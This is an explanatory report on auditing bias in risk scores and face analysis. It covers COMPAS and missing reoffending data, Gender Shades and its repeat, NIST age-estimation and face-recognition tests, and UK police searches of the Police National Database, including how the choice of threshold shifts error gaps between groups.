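Without a second outcome, an auditor can ask how much unrecorded reoffending would change the result. Fogliato and colleagues did this for COMPAS by supposing that some white defendants had reoffended without being caught, while the records for Black defendants were complete. If 20 of the more than 2,000 white defendants in the sample were uncaught reoffenders, all with a score of 8, COMPAS would fail a statistical test of calibration. It would take 30 if they were spread more evenly across the scores. The test result is therefore fragile, although a difference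 large enough to be detected by the test might still be small.

Larger numbers could change the main findings of the COMPAS dispute. With the 296 unrecorded white reoffenders needed to equalise the base rates, the effect on the other measures depends on how COMPAS had rated those people, as ProPublica's counts show:

| Assumption about the 296 | False positive rate | False negative rate | Positive predictive value |
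|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants, all 296 rated Low | 29% | 60% | 59% |
| White defendants, 296 flagged as often as others with no new arrest | 23% | 55% | 67% |
| White defendants, all 296 flagged | 4% | 37% | 94% |
| Black defendants, as recorded | 45% | 28% | 63% |

In every case, Black defendants still have the higher false positive rate and the lower false negative rate, so equal rates of offending would not have removed the disparity that ProPublica found. Northpointe's evidence is less secure, because in the middle case 67% of flagged white defendants reoffend compared with 63% of flagged Black defendants. A flag would then overstate Black defendants' risk relative to white defendants'. These figures assume that every unrecorded reoffender was white, and the comparison could shift the other way if police had missed more Black reoffenders.

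Zanger-Tishler and colleagues faced the same gap in the records when they studied 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county, so they had to simulate who reoffended. They asked whether a risk score should include whether a person was arrested in a heavily policed area. Of two people with the same number of past arrests, the one from the heavily policed area has probably committed fewer crimes, because police there catch a larger share of offenders. But that person is more likely to be arrested again. If the area has little effect on behaviour, including it in the score improves predictions of arrest but worsens predictions of crime. They could not tell from the county's data whether that condition held.

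Surveys of crime victims can show whether arrests are out of line with offending for a whole group. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (2021) compared police data with a national survey of victims to see whether differences in offending could account for racial differences in arrests for non-fatal violent crime. But such surveys cannot be matched to individual defendants, so they cannot be used to check whether a COMPAS score of 7 means the same risk of reoffending for Black and white defendants.

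## Error rates by skin type and sex: Gender Shades and its repeat

Auditors of face analysis software can test it on photographs for which they already know the right answer, whereas auditors of COMPAS had to rely on arrest records to judge whether a prediction was right. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) used such photographs to test gender classification software, which labels a photographed face as male or female. This task differs from face recognition, which identifies the person.

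In April and May 2017, Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. They included Face++ because earlier research had found that face recognition systems from Western and Asian countries tended to do better on their own populations. In their documentation, the companies did not report accuracy on existing tests or describe their training data.

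### A test set of parliamentarians

Buolamwini and Gebru first checked who appeared in two existing test sets. IJB-A is a US government set of 500 public figures, designed to be geographically diverse, and Adience is a set made for testing estimates of sex and age. They labelled one photograph of each person by skin type and found few darker-skinned women in either set, so they built their own, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark:

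| Test set | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adience (2014) | 7.4% | 6.4% | 44.6% | 41.6% |
| IJB-A (2015) | 4.4% | 16.0% | 20.2% | 59.4% |
| Pilot Parliaments Benchmark (2017) | 21.3% | 25.0% | 23.3% | 30.3% |

IJB-A contained only 22 darker-skinned women. Such imbalances arise partly because researchers often collect photographs with face-detection software, which leaves out anyone whose face it fails to detect. IJB-A's makers did not use a detector, but most of the people in their set were still lighter-skinned. Earlier tests had also failed to reveal the problem. In 2015 NIST, the US standards agency, found that gender classification was less accurate for women than for men. It used country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity, but none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean.

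The new set has official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments have a high share of women, and most people in the African countries have much darker skin than most people in the Nordic ones. Parliamentarians are also public figures, with photographs on government websites.

Buolamwini and Gebru grouped people by skin type instead of race because racial categories differ between countries and each covers a wide range of skin tones. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to assess skin cancer risk, and a dermatologist decided the final labels. They counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker, so a one-step labeling error would usually not change someone's group. The scale is coarse for darker skin, since three of its six types cover people usually seen as white. The sex labels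 were based on names, titles and appearance. Like the software, they allowed only two categories, which Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledged does not adequately represent transgender people.

### What the averages hid

The table shows the share of each group that the software misclassified:

| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Men | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
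| Women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Lighter skin | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Darker skin | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |

Microsoft's overall error rate of 6.3% is a poor guide to how its software worked for darker-skinned women, whom it misclassified at more than three times that rate. Splitting the results by sex or skin type alone reveals a problem but understates it, because each split groups darker-skinned women with people for whom the software worked better. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the test set but accounted for 61% to 72% of each product's errors.

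Error rates split by only one attribute can also mislead readers about which people a system serves badly. Darker-skinned men had the lowest Face++ error rate of the four subgroups, even though the error rate was 16.5% for darker skin overall and 4.7% for lighter skin.

The error rate for darker-skinned women also cannot be worked out by adding the effects of sex and skin type, so an auditor has to measure this combined, or intersectional, subgroup directly. Compared with lighter-skinned men, Microsoft's error rate was 1.7 points higher for lighter-skinned women and 6.0 points higher for darker-skinned men. Adding these differences would give 7.7% for darker-skinned women, but the actual rate was 20.8%. The same calculation gives 5.9% for Face++ and 18.8% for IBM, but both actual rates were close to 35%.

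The older test sets would have made all three products look much more accurate. If each subgroup's error rate stayed the same, a test with IJB-A's mix of people would cut each product's overall error rate by more than half, to 2.2% for Microsoft, 3.3% for Face++ and 5.1% for IBM. The real figures would probably differ, because the photographs in IJB-A vary more in pose and lighting.

### Which error rate is it?

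Buolamwini and Gebru define their error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which would make it the share of "female" labels that were wrong, but their numbers do not fit that definition. For Face++, the true positive rates as labelled in the table imply about 78 mistakes among the 589 darker-skinned people, or 13%, but the reported error rate is 16.5%. Swapping the labels for predictive value and true positive rate gives about 96 mistakes, or 16%. The other two products' figures also fit better with the labels swapped.

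Face++ therefore labelled 34.5% of darker-skinned women male. When it labelled a darker-skinned person female, it was wrong only about 1% of the time. This does not weaken the audit's finding, because the share of women misclassified is the more natural measure of how well the software works for them.

On the corrected reading, Face++ mislabelled about 94 darker-skinned women and only two darker-skinned men. The software may have been poor at telling darker-skinned women from darker-skinned men, or its threshold may have favoured "male", in which case moving it would have exchanged some errors on women for errors on men. An auditor could tell which from the underlying scores, but Microsoft and Face++ returned only a label. Buolamwini and Gebru criticised the companies for fixing the threshold themselves, which prevented customers from choosing their own trade-off.

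### What controlling the sample achieves

In Broward, different rearrest rates explained much of the gap in false positive rates. Here the base rate is the share of women in each skin group, which the auditors made nearly equal, at 46% of darker-skinned and 43% of lighter-skinned people. The error rate among women also does not depend directly on their share of the group, so base rates cannot explain why the software misclassified darker-skinned women so much more often.

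Predictive values, however, depend on the mix of women and men. Of the darker-skinned people whom Face++ labelled male, about 23% were women. If 10% of the group had been women, the same error rates would have lowered that share to about 4%. A balanced test set is good for comparing how software performs on different groups, but a company that wants to know how often a label will be wrong also needs to know the proportions of women and men among its customers.

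The photographs also differed between groups. The European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose. Because 86% of the African parliamentarians had darker skin, compared with 3% of the Europeans, comparing skin types mostly meant comparing African portraits with Nordic ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis for South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and of good quality and the parliament had members of many skin types. The error rates for darker-skinned women were 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM, and Microsoft made no errors on anyone else. Only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women, so the rates for that group are imprecise, but the South African results make it unlikely that picture quality explains the gap.

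The auditors could not establish what in the software caused the errors because they had no access to the training data. They suggested that darker skin might be associated with facial shapes or styles of dress and grooming that were rare in that data. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) then tested how much features such as skin type and hair influence the result. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) summarises the evidence as showing that classification was mostly stable across skin types and that skin type alone had minimal effect. Skin type can therefore be a good way to identify the people for whom software fails, even when it is not the cause. Developers who only corrected the exposure of their photographs might have left most of the gap in error rates in place.

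The audit also did not examine who used these products or what happened to people they misclassified, which might range from seeing a badly chosen advertisement to something more serious. Official portraits are easy to classify because the pose is steady and the face is neutral or smiling, and Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on everyday photographs.

### The 2019 repeat

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, tested the three companies' software again in August 2018, using the same portraits. They also tested two companies that *Gender Shades* had not named, Amazon and Kairos. The error rates were:

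| Company | Everyone, 2017 | Everyone, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions of their software within seven months of the original audit. Error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, although IBM still misclassified about one in six of them. The portraits had not changed, so the improvement must have come from the software. Amazon and Kairos had results similar to those of the named companies a year earlier, with about three quarters of their errors on darker-skinned women.

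This is fairly good evidence that publishing a gap and naming the companies responsible can get them to fix it. The improvement was fast and concentrated in the worst-served group, which fits that explanation. But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so the comparison cannot show whether they had improved more slowly than the others or started out worse. The named companies also knew about the test set, which Buolamwini and Gebru had offered for download. A company could have tuned its software to portraits of this kind without improving it as much for other photographs. Testing the software on a new set of faces would have checked for this.

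The results also show that publicity is a limited remedy. Amazon and Kairos could have read *Gender Shades* and run the same test on their own products, but both still had a large gap about six months after its publication.

### Amazon's objections

Amazon disputed the results in January 2019. Matt Wood, a senior manager at its cloud computing business, objected that the auditors had tested facial analysis, and that their results could not be used to judge the accuracy of facial recognition, which Amazon was selling to police. He also criticized how they had handled confidence scores and pointed out that Amazon recommended a 99% threshold for police use of facial recognition.

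Dozens of AI researchers replied in an open letter that spring. They argued that bias in one kind of face software is a reason for concern about the other, and that no law required police to follow Amazon's recommendations. They asked the company to stop selling its software to police.

Amazon was right that the tasks are different. NIST similarly distinguishes age estimation from face recognition. Developers train age estimation software on faces of known age and face recognition software on pairs of photographs labelled by identity. An error rate for one task does not establish the error rate for the other. But this objection does not rebut the finding about the product Raji and Buolamwini tested, which misclassified nearly a third of darker-skinned women.

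The threshold objection is weaker. The 99% recommendation applied to matching faces, not to labeling them male or female. A customer could ignore low-confidence gender labels, but that would replace some wrong answers with no answer, probably more often for some groups than others. In the original audit, IBM's confidence scores were near 1 for lighter-skinned people but ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women. With a strict threshold, an auditor would also have to compare how often the software gives each group no answer.

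### Age estimation in 2025 and 2026

The products in these two audits are now out of date. NIST's continuing tests of software that estimates age, which websites and shops use to keep minors away from restricted products, give a more recent picture of face analysis. In 2014, the most accurate algorithm NIST tested on a collection of visa photographs was wrong by 4.3 years on average. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reported that the lowest average error on the same photographs had fallen to 3.1 years.

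For a shop that sells alcohol, the average error matters less than how often the software accepts a minor. Many shops use a safety margin. Under Challenge 25, for example, the software accepts only people who appear to be at least 25, and staff ask everyone else for proof of age. A false positive is then a person under 18 whom the software accepts. In the August 2025 update of the NIST report, 30 of the 33 algorithms had a higher false positive rate for girls aged 14 to 17 than for boys.

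That comparison has a flaw, which Hanaoka and colleagues point out. The sample was not balanced by age, and older teenagers are much easier to mistake for adults. One algorithm wrongly accepted 2% of 14-year-olds and 10% of 17-year-olds. If the girls in the sample were older than the boys, they would have more false positives even if the software treated both sexes alike. The report therefore also gives results for 17-year-olds only, by sex and region of birth. These are the false positive rates for five of the algorithms:

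| Algorithm | Girls, East Africa | Girls, East Asia | Girls, Eastern Europe | Boys, East Africa | Boys, East Asia | Boys, Eastern Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regula 000 | 7% | 1% | 2% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Innovatrics 001 | 17% | 1% | 2% | 2% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Yoti 003 | 11% | 12% | 5% | 1% | 2% | 0.6% |
| Dermalog 002 | 11% | 29% | 31% | 7% | 5% | 6% |
| Neurotechnology 001 | 8% | 26% | 14% | 12% | 37% | 6% |

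Averages can still hide a large gap. Innovatrics 001 wrongly accepted 4.8% of 17-year-olds across both sexes and six regions, but 17% of East African girls. For 22 of the 33 algorithms, East African girls had the highest rate of the six groups in the table. Some of these groups are small, so a few of those rankings could be due to chance.

Testing many products on the same photographs also helps diagnose the cause of errors. Dermalog 002 wrongly accepted 31% of Eastern European girls, and Regula 000 only 2%. The photographs and the girls' appearance were the same for both products, so the difference must come at least partly from how the developers built or trained the software.

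NIST groups people by region of birth as a rough guide to ethnicity. Hanaoka and colleagues chose not to estimate skin tone from the photographs, partly for technical reasons and partly because they expect facial recognition software to respond to many other features, such as cheekbones and jaw shape. That expectation fits the follow-up research on *Gender Shades*, but grouping by region of birth cannot show how well the software works for people of African descent born in Europe or the United States.

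To summarise differences between regions, NIST (2026) uses the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is zero when every group has the same error rate and rises as the rates become more unequal. NIST describes lower values as more equitable, but an algorithm with a low Gini can still have high error rates in every region. Among 17-year-old boys, an algorithm from Hangzhuo Ailu had a Gini of 0.15 but wrongly accepted between 34% and 68% of them, depending on region. Regula 000 had a Gini of 0.66 but would protect children better, because it wrongly accepted only about 3% in its worst region.

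According to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, average errors and some differences between groups were falling among age estimation algorithms submitted by May 2026. Innovatrics had lower average errors for East African men and women, and Cognitec had lower average errors for East African women. Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*, reported that the rankings change with the age threshold, the demographic group and the resolution of the photographs.

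The other type of error can favour women. Biometric Update reported that an Entrust algorithm had one of the lowest false negative rates in NIST's tests so far, at 6.0% for women and 12.8% for men. It therefore judged adult men to be too young about twice as often as adult women. If software tends to overestimate women's ages relative to men's, more girls will pass the check and fewer women will have to prove their age.

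## False matches and thresholds: NIST and the British police tests

Face recognition software converts each photographed face into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. The software misses a match if two photographs of the same person score below a set threshold, and it makes a false match if photographs of two different people score above it. Who is harmed by a false match depends largely on how many faces the software compares.

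### One face or millions

In one-to-one comparison, the software checks whether people are who they claim to be, for example when they unlock a phone. The false match rate is the share of pairs of different people that the software accepts as the same person. A false match harms the phone's owner by letting an impostor in, so groups with a high false match rate get weaker protection. A missed match is usually a nuisance, because the owner can try again.

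In one-to-many search, the software compares one photograph, called the probe, with every photograph in a database. It returns either a fixed number of the most similar faces or only those above a threshold. Auditors measure two rates:

- The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that return at least one face above the threshold.
- The true positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are in the database that return the right person.

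A false match in such a search can turn an innocent person into a suspect. In live recognition, cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist, and a false match can lead police to stop the wrong person. In retrospective recognition, police search for an unknown person's face, perhaps from a security camera, among photographs of people they have arrested before. A false match can then implicate someone in the database who looks like that person. British police mainly use retrospective recognition. POST, the UK Parliament's research office for science and technology, counted 13 of 43 forces using live recognition as of March 2026.

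Larger databases produce more false matches. If every comparison between two different people has the same small probability f of a false match, independently of the others, a search of N photographs returns at least one with probability

1 − (1 − f)^N.

If f is 3 in 100,000, the probability of at least one false match is 3% when searching 1,000 photographs and 95% when searching 100,000. Police databases therefore need a much stricter threshold than phones do. The mix of people in the database matters too, because most false matches are between people of similar age, sex and ancestry. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a web page of current test results, cautions that some search software does not work as a series of separate comparisons, so auditors have to test searches directly.

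### NIST's 2019 study

*Gender Shades* and the audit that repeated it tested gender classification, but many people cited them as evidence about face recognition. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, tested face recognition itself. They ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers, mostly companies, on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from four US government collections: police mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. Only the mugshots came with a record of race. For the other collections, the researchers used country of birth in place of race and included only 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

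False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and in some cases by more than 100. Rates of missed matches usually differed by less than a factor of three. In the good-quality application photographs, false positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. They were also more common among women than men, and among children and the elderly than middle-aged adults.

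Several algorithms from Chinese developers reversed part of this pattern, with low false positive rates for East Asian faces. NIST tested every algorithm on the same photographs, so the reversal must come from the software. According to NIST's results page, one likely cause is training on too few faces from a group, which can lead an algorithm to give pairs of different people in that group scores too close to those of real matches.

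Missed matches had a different cause, the quality of the photographs. Police take mugshots with equipment designed to photograph all races well, and in these Black and white Americans had the lowest rates of missed matches. In the hurried border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean had higher rates than others. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and a camera at a fixed height photographs very tall or short people at an angle. An auditor who finds a gap in missed matches should therefore check the cameras first, while a gap in false matches on good photographs suggests a problem with the algorithm.

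Some of the most accurate search algorithms had no detectable gap in false positives. With COMPAS, unequal base rates forced a choice between measures. Nothing comparable forces a gap in false positives here, because the false positive identification rate covers only searches for people who are not in the database.

Grother and colleagues also criticised how academics report such gaps. Most studies set a separate threshold for each group so that all groups had the same false positive rate, then compared missed matches. Real systems almost always apply one threshold to everyone, so using separate thresholds hides the false positive gap that people would experience. Grother and colleagues recommended reporting both error rates for every group at the threshold in use.

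### Summarising fifty groups

NIST last updated its current table of false match gaps on March 5, 2025. For the table, NIST compares good portraits of two people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. With five regions, five age groups and two sexes, each algorithm has fifty false match rates. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that the overall rate is 3 in 100,000 and condenses the fifty rates into several summary measures.

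An invented algorithm with only three groups, and false match rates of 1, 10 and 100 per million comparisons, gives these values:

| Summary measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Worst rate divided by best rate | 100 |
| Worst rate divided by the ordinary average | 2.7 |
| Worst rate divided by the geometric mean | 10 |
| Average distance from the geometric mean, in powers of ten | 0.67 |

The ordinary average of the three rates is 37. Most of that comes from the worst group, so dividing the worst rate by the average makes the gap look small. This ratio can never exceed the number of groups. The geometric mean, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product, is less sensitive to one very high rate. The ratio of worst to best is the easiest to understand, but it leaves out the other 48 groups in NIST's table and can be very large when the best rate is almost zero.

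News stories tend to quote that last ratio. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells face comparison software, cites the Federation of American Scientists as reporting that, in the best-performing system as of March 2025, West African women over 65 had a false positive rate 358 times that of Eastern European men between 35 and 50. The ratio would be about 358 whether the two rates were 1 in 28,000 and 1 in 10 million or 1 in 28 and 1 in 10,000. Whether such a gap matters in practice depends on the rates themselves and on the size of the database.

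### Testing the Police National Database

British police can search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, which all UK forces share. They run about 25,000 face searches a month, using software from Cognitec. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing in England and Wales, commissioned a test from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute. The results appeared in the laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which is dated October but was published in December.

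The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers aged 12 to 76, whom the Metropolitan Police had recruited in 2022 for an earlier test of another company's software. The volunteers came from agencies for actors and film extras and from a youth organisation, the Police Cadets. The test database held about 180,000 real custody photographs, with about 30,000 each of Asian, Black and white women and men. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's own photograph in the database and 3,914 without it.

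With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, so it was almost perfect for every group. But a search without a threshold always returns someone, even if the right person is not there. Adding a threshold gave these results:

| Threshold | False positives, white | False positives, Asian | False positives, Black | Right person found, white | Right person found, Asian | Right person found, Black |
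|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| 0.75 | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 99.1% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| 0.80 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 98.7% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| 0.85 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 96.9% | 99.2% | 96.8% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.3% | 97.9% | 86.9% |

At a threshold of 0.80, about 1 in 18 searches for a Black volunteer who was not in the database returned a false match, compared with 1 in 2,500 for a white volunteer. The white rate is so close to zero that the exact ratio between the two rates means little.

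As in *Gender Shades*, an ethnic group's average can differ greatly from the rates for subgroups within it. At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. Among Asian volunteers, it was higher for men (5.3%) than for women (3.0%), though that difference could easily be due to chance. By age, the rate was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over.

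### How the threshold moves the gap

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removed every false positive, and so the gap in false positives, but it opened a gap in correct identifications. Among volunteers who were in the database, the share the software found fell from about 99% in each group to 98% for Asian, 91% for white and 87% for Black volunteers. Black women had by far the most false positives at 0.80, but at 0.90 the software missed Black men most often, finding only 83% of them.

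These errors harm different people. A missed match may benefit an offender who stays unidentified, but it harms the victim and the police. If offenders from one group are harder to identify, their victims are less likely to see the crime solved.

The table also suggests that the software's problem with Asian faces differs from its problem with Black faces. For Asian volunteers, scores ran high whether or not two photographs showed the same person, which produced more false positives and more correct identifications. A slightly higher threshold corrects this. At 0.85, Asian volunteers had a false positive rate of 0.2% and a correct identification rate of 99.2%, close to the 0.04% and 98.7% for white volunteers at 0.80. For Black volunteers, both figures were still somewhat worse at 0.85, at 0.6% and 96.8%. The software seems to have been less able to tell Black people apart, which no threshold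 can fix. The remaining differences are small, though, and chance may explain part of them.

Police could avoid most of the problem on photographs like these by using a single threshold for everyone. At 0.85, the software correctly identified 96.9% of white and 96.8% of Black volunteers, and the laboratory judged the differences in false positives too small to test for significance. This threshold reduced correct identifications overall from 99.0% to 97.4%. Black women still had a false positive rate of 1.2%, however, and the software missed nearly 5% of Black men.

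The laboratory's photographs were mostly sharp and well framed, with the eyes about 200 pixels apart. Police often have only a blurred still from a security camera, and the laboratory noted that they may need to adjust the threshold to suit their image quality. A threshold that works well for selfies could miss many true matches in blurred stills.

The real database is also much larger than the test database and has a different mix of people. If it had the same ethnic mix as the arrest figures in the laboratory's report, it would contain about 260 times as many white faces as the test database, but only about 30 times as many Black faces. At the same threshold, false positives would become more common for every group, and would probably increase fastest for white people. The ratio between groups would then shrink, even though Black people would be falsely matched more often than in the test.

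### Who ends up on the list

The false positive rates above are grouped by the ethnicity of the person in the probe, but in a retrospective search the person at risk is the one in the database. The laboratory therefore also counted who appeared as the top candidate in searches for absent people. It weighted the results to show what would happen if the people in the probes had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as people arrested:

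| Group | Share of arrests | Share of false top candidates, no threshold | Share of false top candidates, threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 1% | 4% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 19% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 10% | 16% |
| White women | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 47% | 29% |

White men would still be the largest group among the false candidates at either setting, because police search for them most often. But at a threshold of 0.70, Black women's share of the false candidates would be about nine times their share of arrests, and Asian men's share would be nearly four times theirs.

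Adding a threshold of 0.70 raises Black women's share of false top candidates from 4% to 9%, but it lowers each Black woman's risk of being falsely matched. In 1,000 searches for absent people, every search returns a false top candidate if there is no threshold, and about 40 of these candidates are Black women. The threshold reduces the number of searches that return anyone to about 130, and about 12 of those top candidates are Black women. An auditor who looked only at shares would conclude that the threshold had made things worse for Black women.

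An auditor who looked only at false positive identification rates would make the opposite mistake about searches without a threshold, where the rate is 100% for every group and parity is therefore perfect. Grother and colleagues call differences between groups immaterial in these searches, because the software always returns the same number of candidates and the outcome depends on the people who review them. The laboratory's data mostly support this. When it weighted the probes equally across the six groups, Black women were 20% of top candidates and white men 13%, compared with 17% for each group in an even split.

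The laboratory concluded that the choice of whom to search for can affect the candidate lists more than bias in the algorithm does. Police can therefore create a disparity even with unbiased software. South Wales Police also lets officers on patrol scan people's faces to check their identity. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) links to 2025 figures showing that ethnic minorities were 24% of the people officers chose to scan and about 7% of the local population.

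### Three meanings of "equitable"

The laboratory offered three ways in which a system could count as equitable:

- Its performance does not vary between groups, for example because there are no false positives at all at the threshold in use.
- Its performance varies, but not by a statistically significant amount.
- Its performance varies, but the difference is inconsequential for the people affected in actual use.

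At a setting of 0.90, the Cognitec software meets the strictest definition for false positives but not for correct identifications. The statistical definition is easier to meet when an auditor tests fewer people, because a small test can detect only large gaps. The definition based on consequences is closest to what the people in the database care about, but a laboratory cannot check it alone because it depends on the threshold police choose, the mix of people in the database and how carefully officers review the candidates. The laboratory's test left out officers' reviews.

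### A threshold raised and restored

Police leaders knew about the gap more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, a joint investigation by Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, traces the events through internal documents. In September 2024, police chiefs learned that the software produced more false matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

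Under the higher threshold, the share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, the number with a potential match would fall from about 14,000 to 3,500. The council's documents describe a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

The drop is much larger than expected from the laboratory's results if most of the lost matches had been correct, since raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lowered the rate of correct identifications by only seven percentage points in the test. Most of the lost matches may have been false, in which case police lost little of value. Or true matches from poor security camera images may score low, in which case police lost many real leads. Police could have tested these explanations by counting how many potential matches officers confirmed before and after the change, but the published figures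 cover only potential matches. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, asked whether facial recognition was useful only if its users accepted racial and gender bias.

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold forces now use. But the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test reports a correct match rate above 99% at the operational setting, and the laboratory's results reach that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower. As the threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.70, the false positive rate rises from 10% to 72% for Black women and from 0.1% to 15% for white women. The Home Office said the algorithm was more likely to include some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances", which understates the problem if those circumstances include the setting police normally use.

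The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data protection law, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointed nobody had told it about the bias despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. After a software update in 2021, Home Office tests had already found more false positives for women than for men, along with seven times as many correct matches as before.

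### The replacement algorithm and live recognition

The Home Office bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia and told reporters it had "no statistically significant bias". Its written summary makes a weaker claim, that police can use the new algorithm at settings with no significant variation between groups. Such settings protect people only if police are required to use them. The old algorithm would nearly have met the same standard for false positives, since the gap between groups disappeared at a setting of 0.90 and was too small to test at 0.85.

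Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights noticed the same gap in the wording. In *Facial Recognition Technology*, a March 2026 letter to the home secretary, its chair, Lord Alton, asked whether police had to keep to the unbiased settings and whether forces outside the pilot of the new algorithm were still using the old one.

The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) records that Essex Police paused its live facial recognition deployments after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks, before the regulator had begun its audit of the force. An investigation followed, and the regulator was still working with Essex on those risks in March 2026. In the national database, by contrast, the chiefs went back to a setting with a known gap.

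### Human review

The Home Office's main defence is that people make every decision. A trained operator compares the candidate images with the probe image, an investigating officer checks the operator's choice, and police must find other evidence before they act. The Home Office argues that this human review makes the gap, in the laboratory's terms, inconsequential. Police reissued their training and guidance after the test.

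The argument is reasonable in principle, but the reviewers' task is hard. A false candidate is one of the most similar faces among 19 million, so it will probably also look like the person in the probe to a human. Grother and colleagues cite research in which people often matched unfamiliar faces poorly, varied widely in ability, and performed differently depending on their own race and sex and those of the person pictured.

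The Home Office asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces were using retrospective facial recognition, and the inspectors published their findings on November 11, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, which summarised the Guardian's coverage, some investigators did not know that results were intelligence, not evidence, and some made too few further enquiries before acting on a potential match. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on the results that they acted inappropriately. Users also uploaded photographs that were blurred or showed several faces.

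The inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. They also found that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. Anyone whose photograph stays in the database can be falsely matched, so keeping these photographs puts more people at risk.

According to CaraComp, the inspectors counted 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. Under the stricter threshold of 2024, only 14% of searches did, so if the 74% figure is right, forces were not using a threshold nearly that strict.

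These findings weaken the Home Office's defence considerably. Human review probably stops many false matches, but the department relied on every officer knowing that a match needs corroboration, and some did not know this.

### From laboratory gaps to wrongful arrests

As of November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from face searches of the national database, according to documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, also knew of nobody whom the bias had harmed, but attributed this more to luck than to design, since police had used the technology without adequate safeguards. Nobody has counted how many people police questioned after a false match.

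Allegations of wrongful arrest have since emerged, and Lord Alton's letter mentions several involving men from ethnic minorities, including one more recent than the laboratory's report. It cites a February 2026 Guardian story about an Asian man whom police arrested for a burglary 100 miles away after a facial recognition error. Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, is suing the Metropolitan Police after live facial recognition cameras in London misidentified him. Police did not arrest him, but he says they held him for 30 minutes while he proved his identity. His case concerns a different system, so it is not evidence about the national database.

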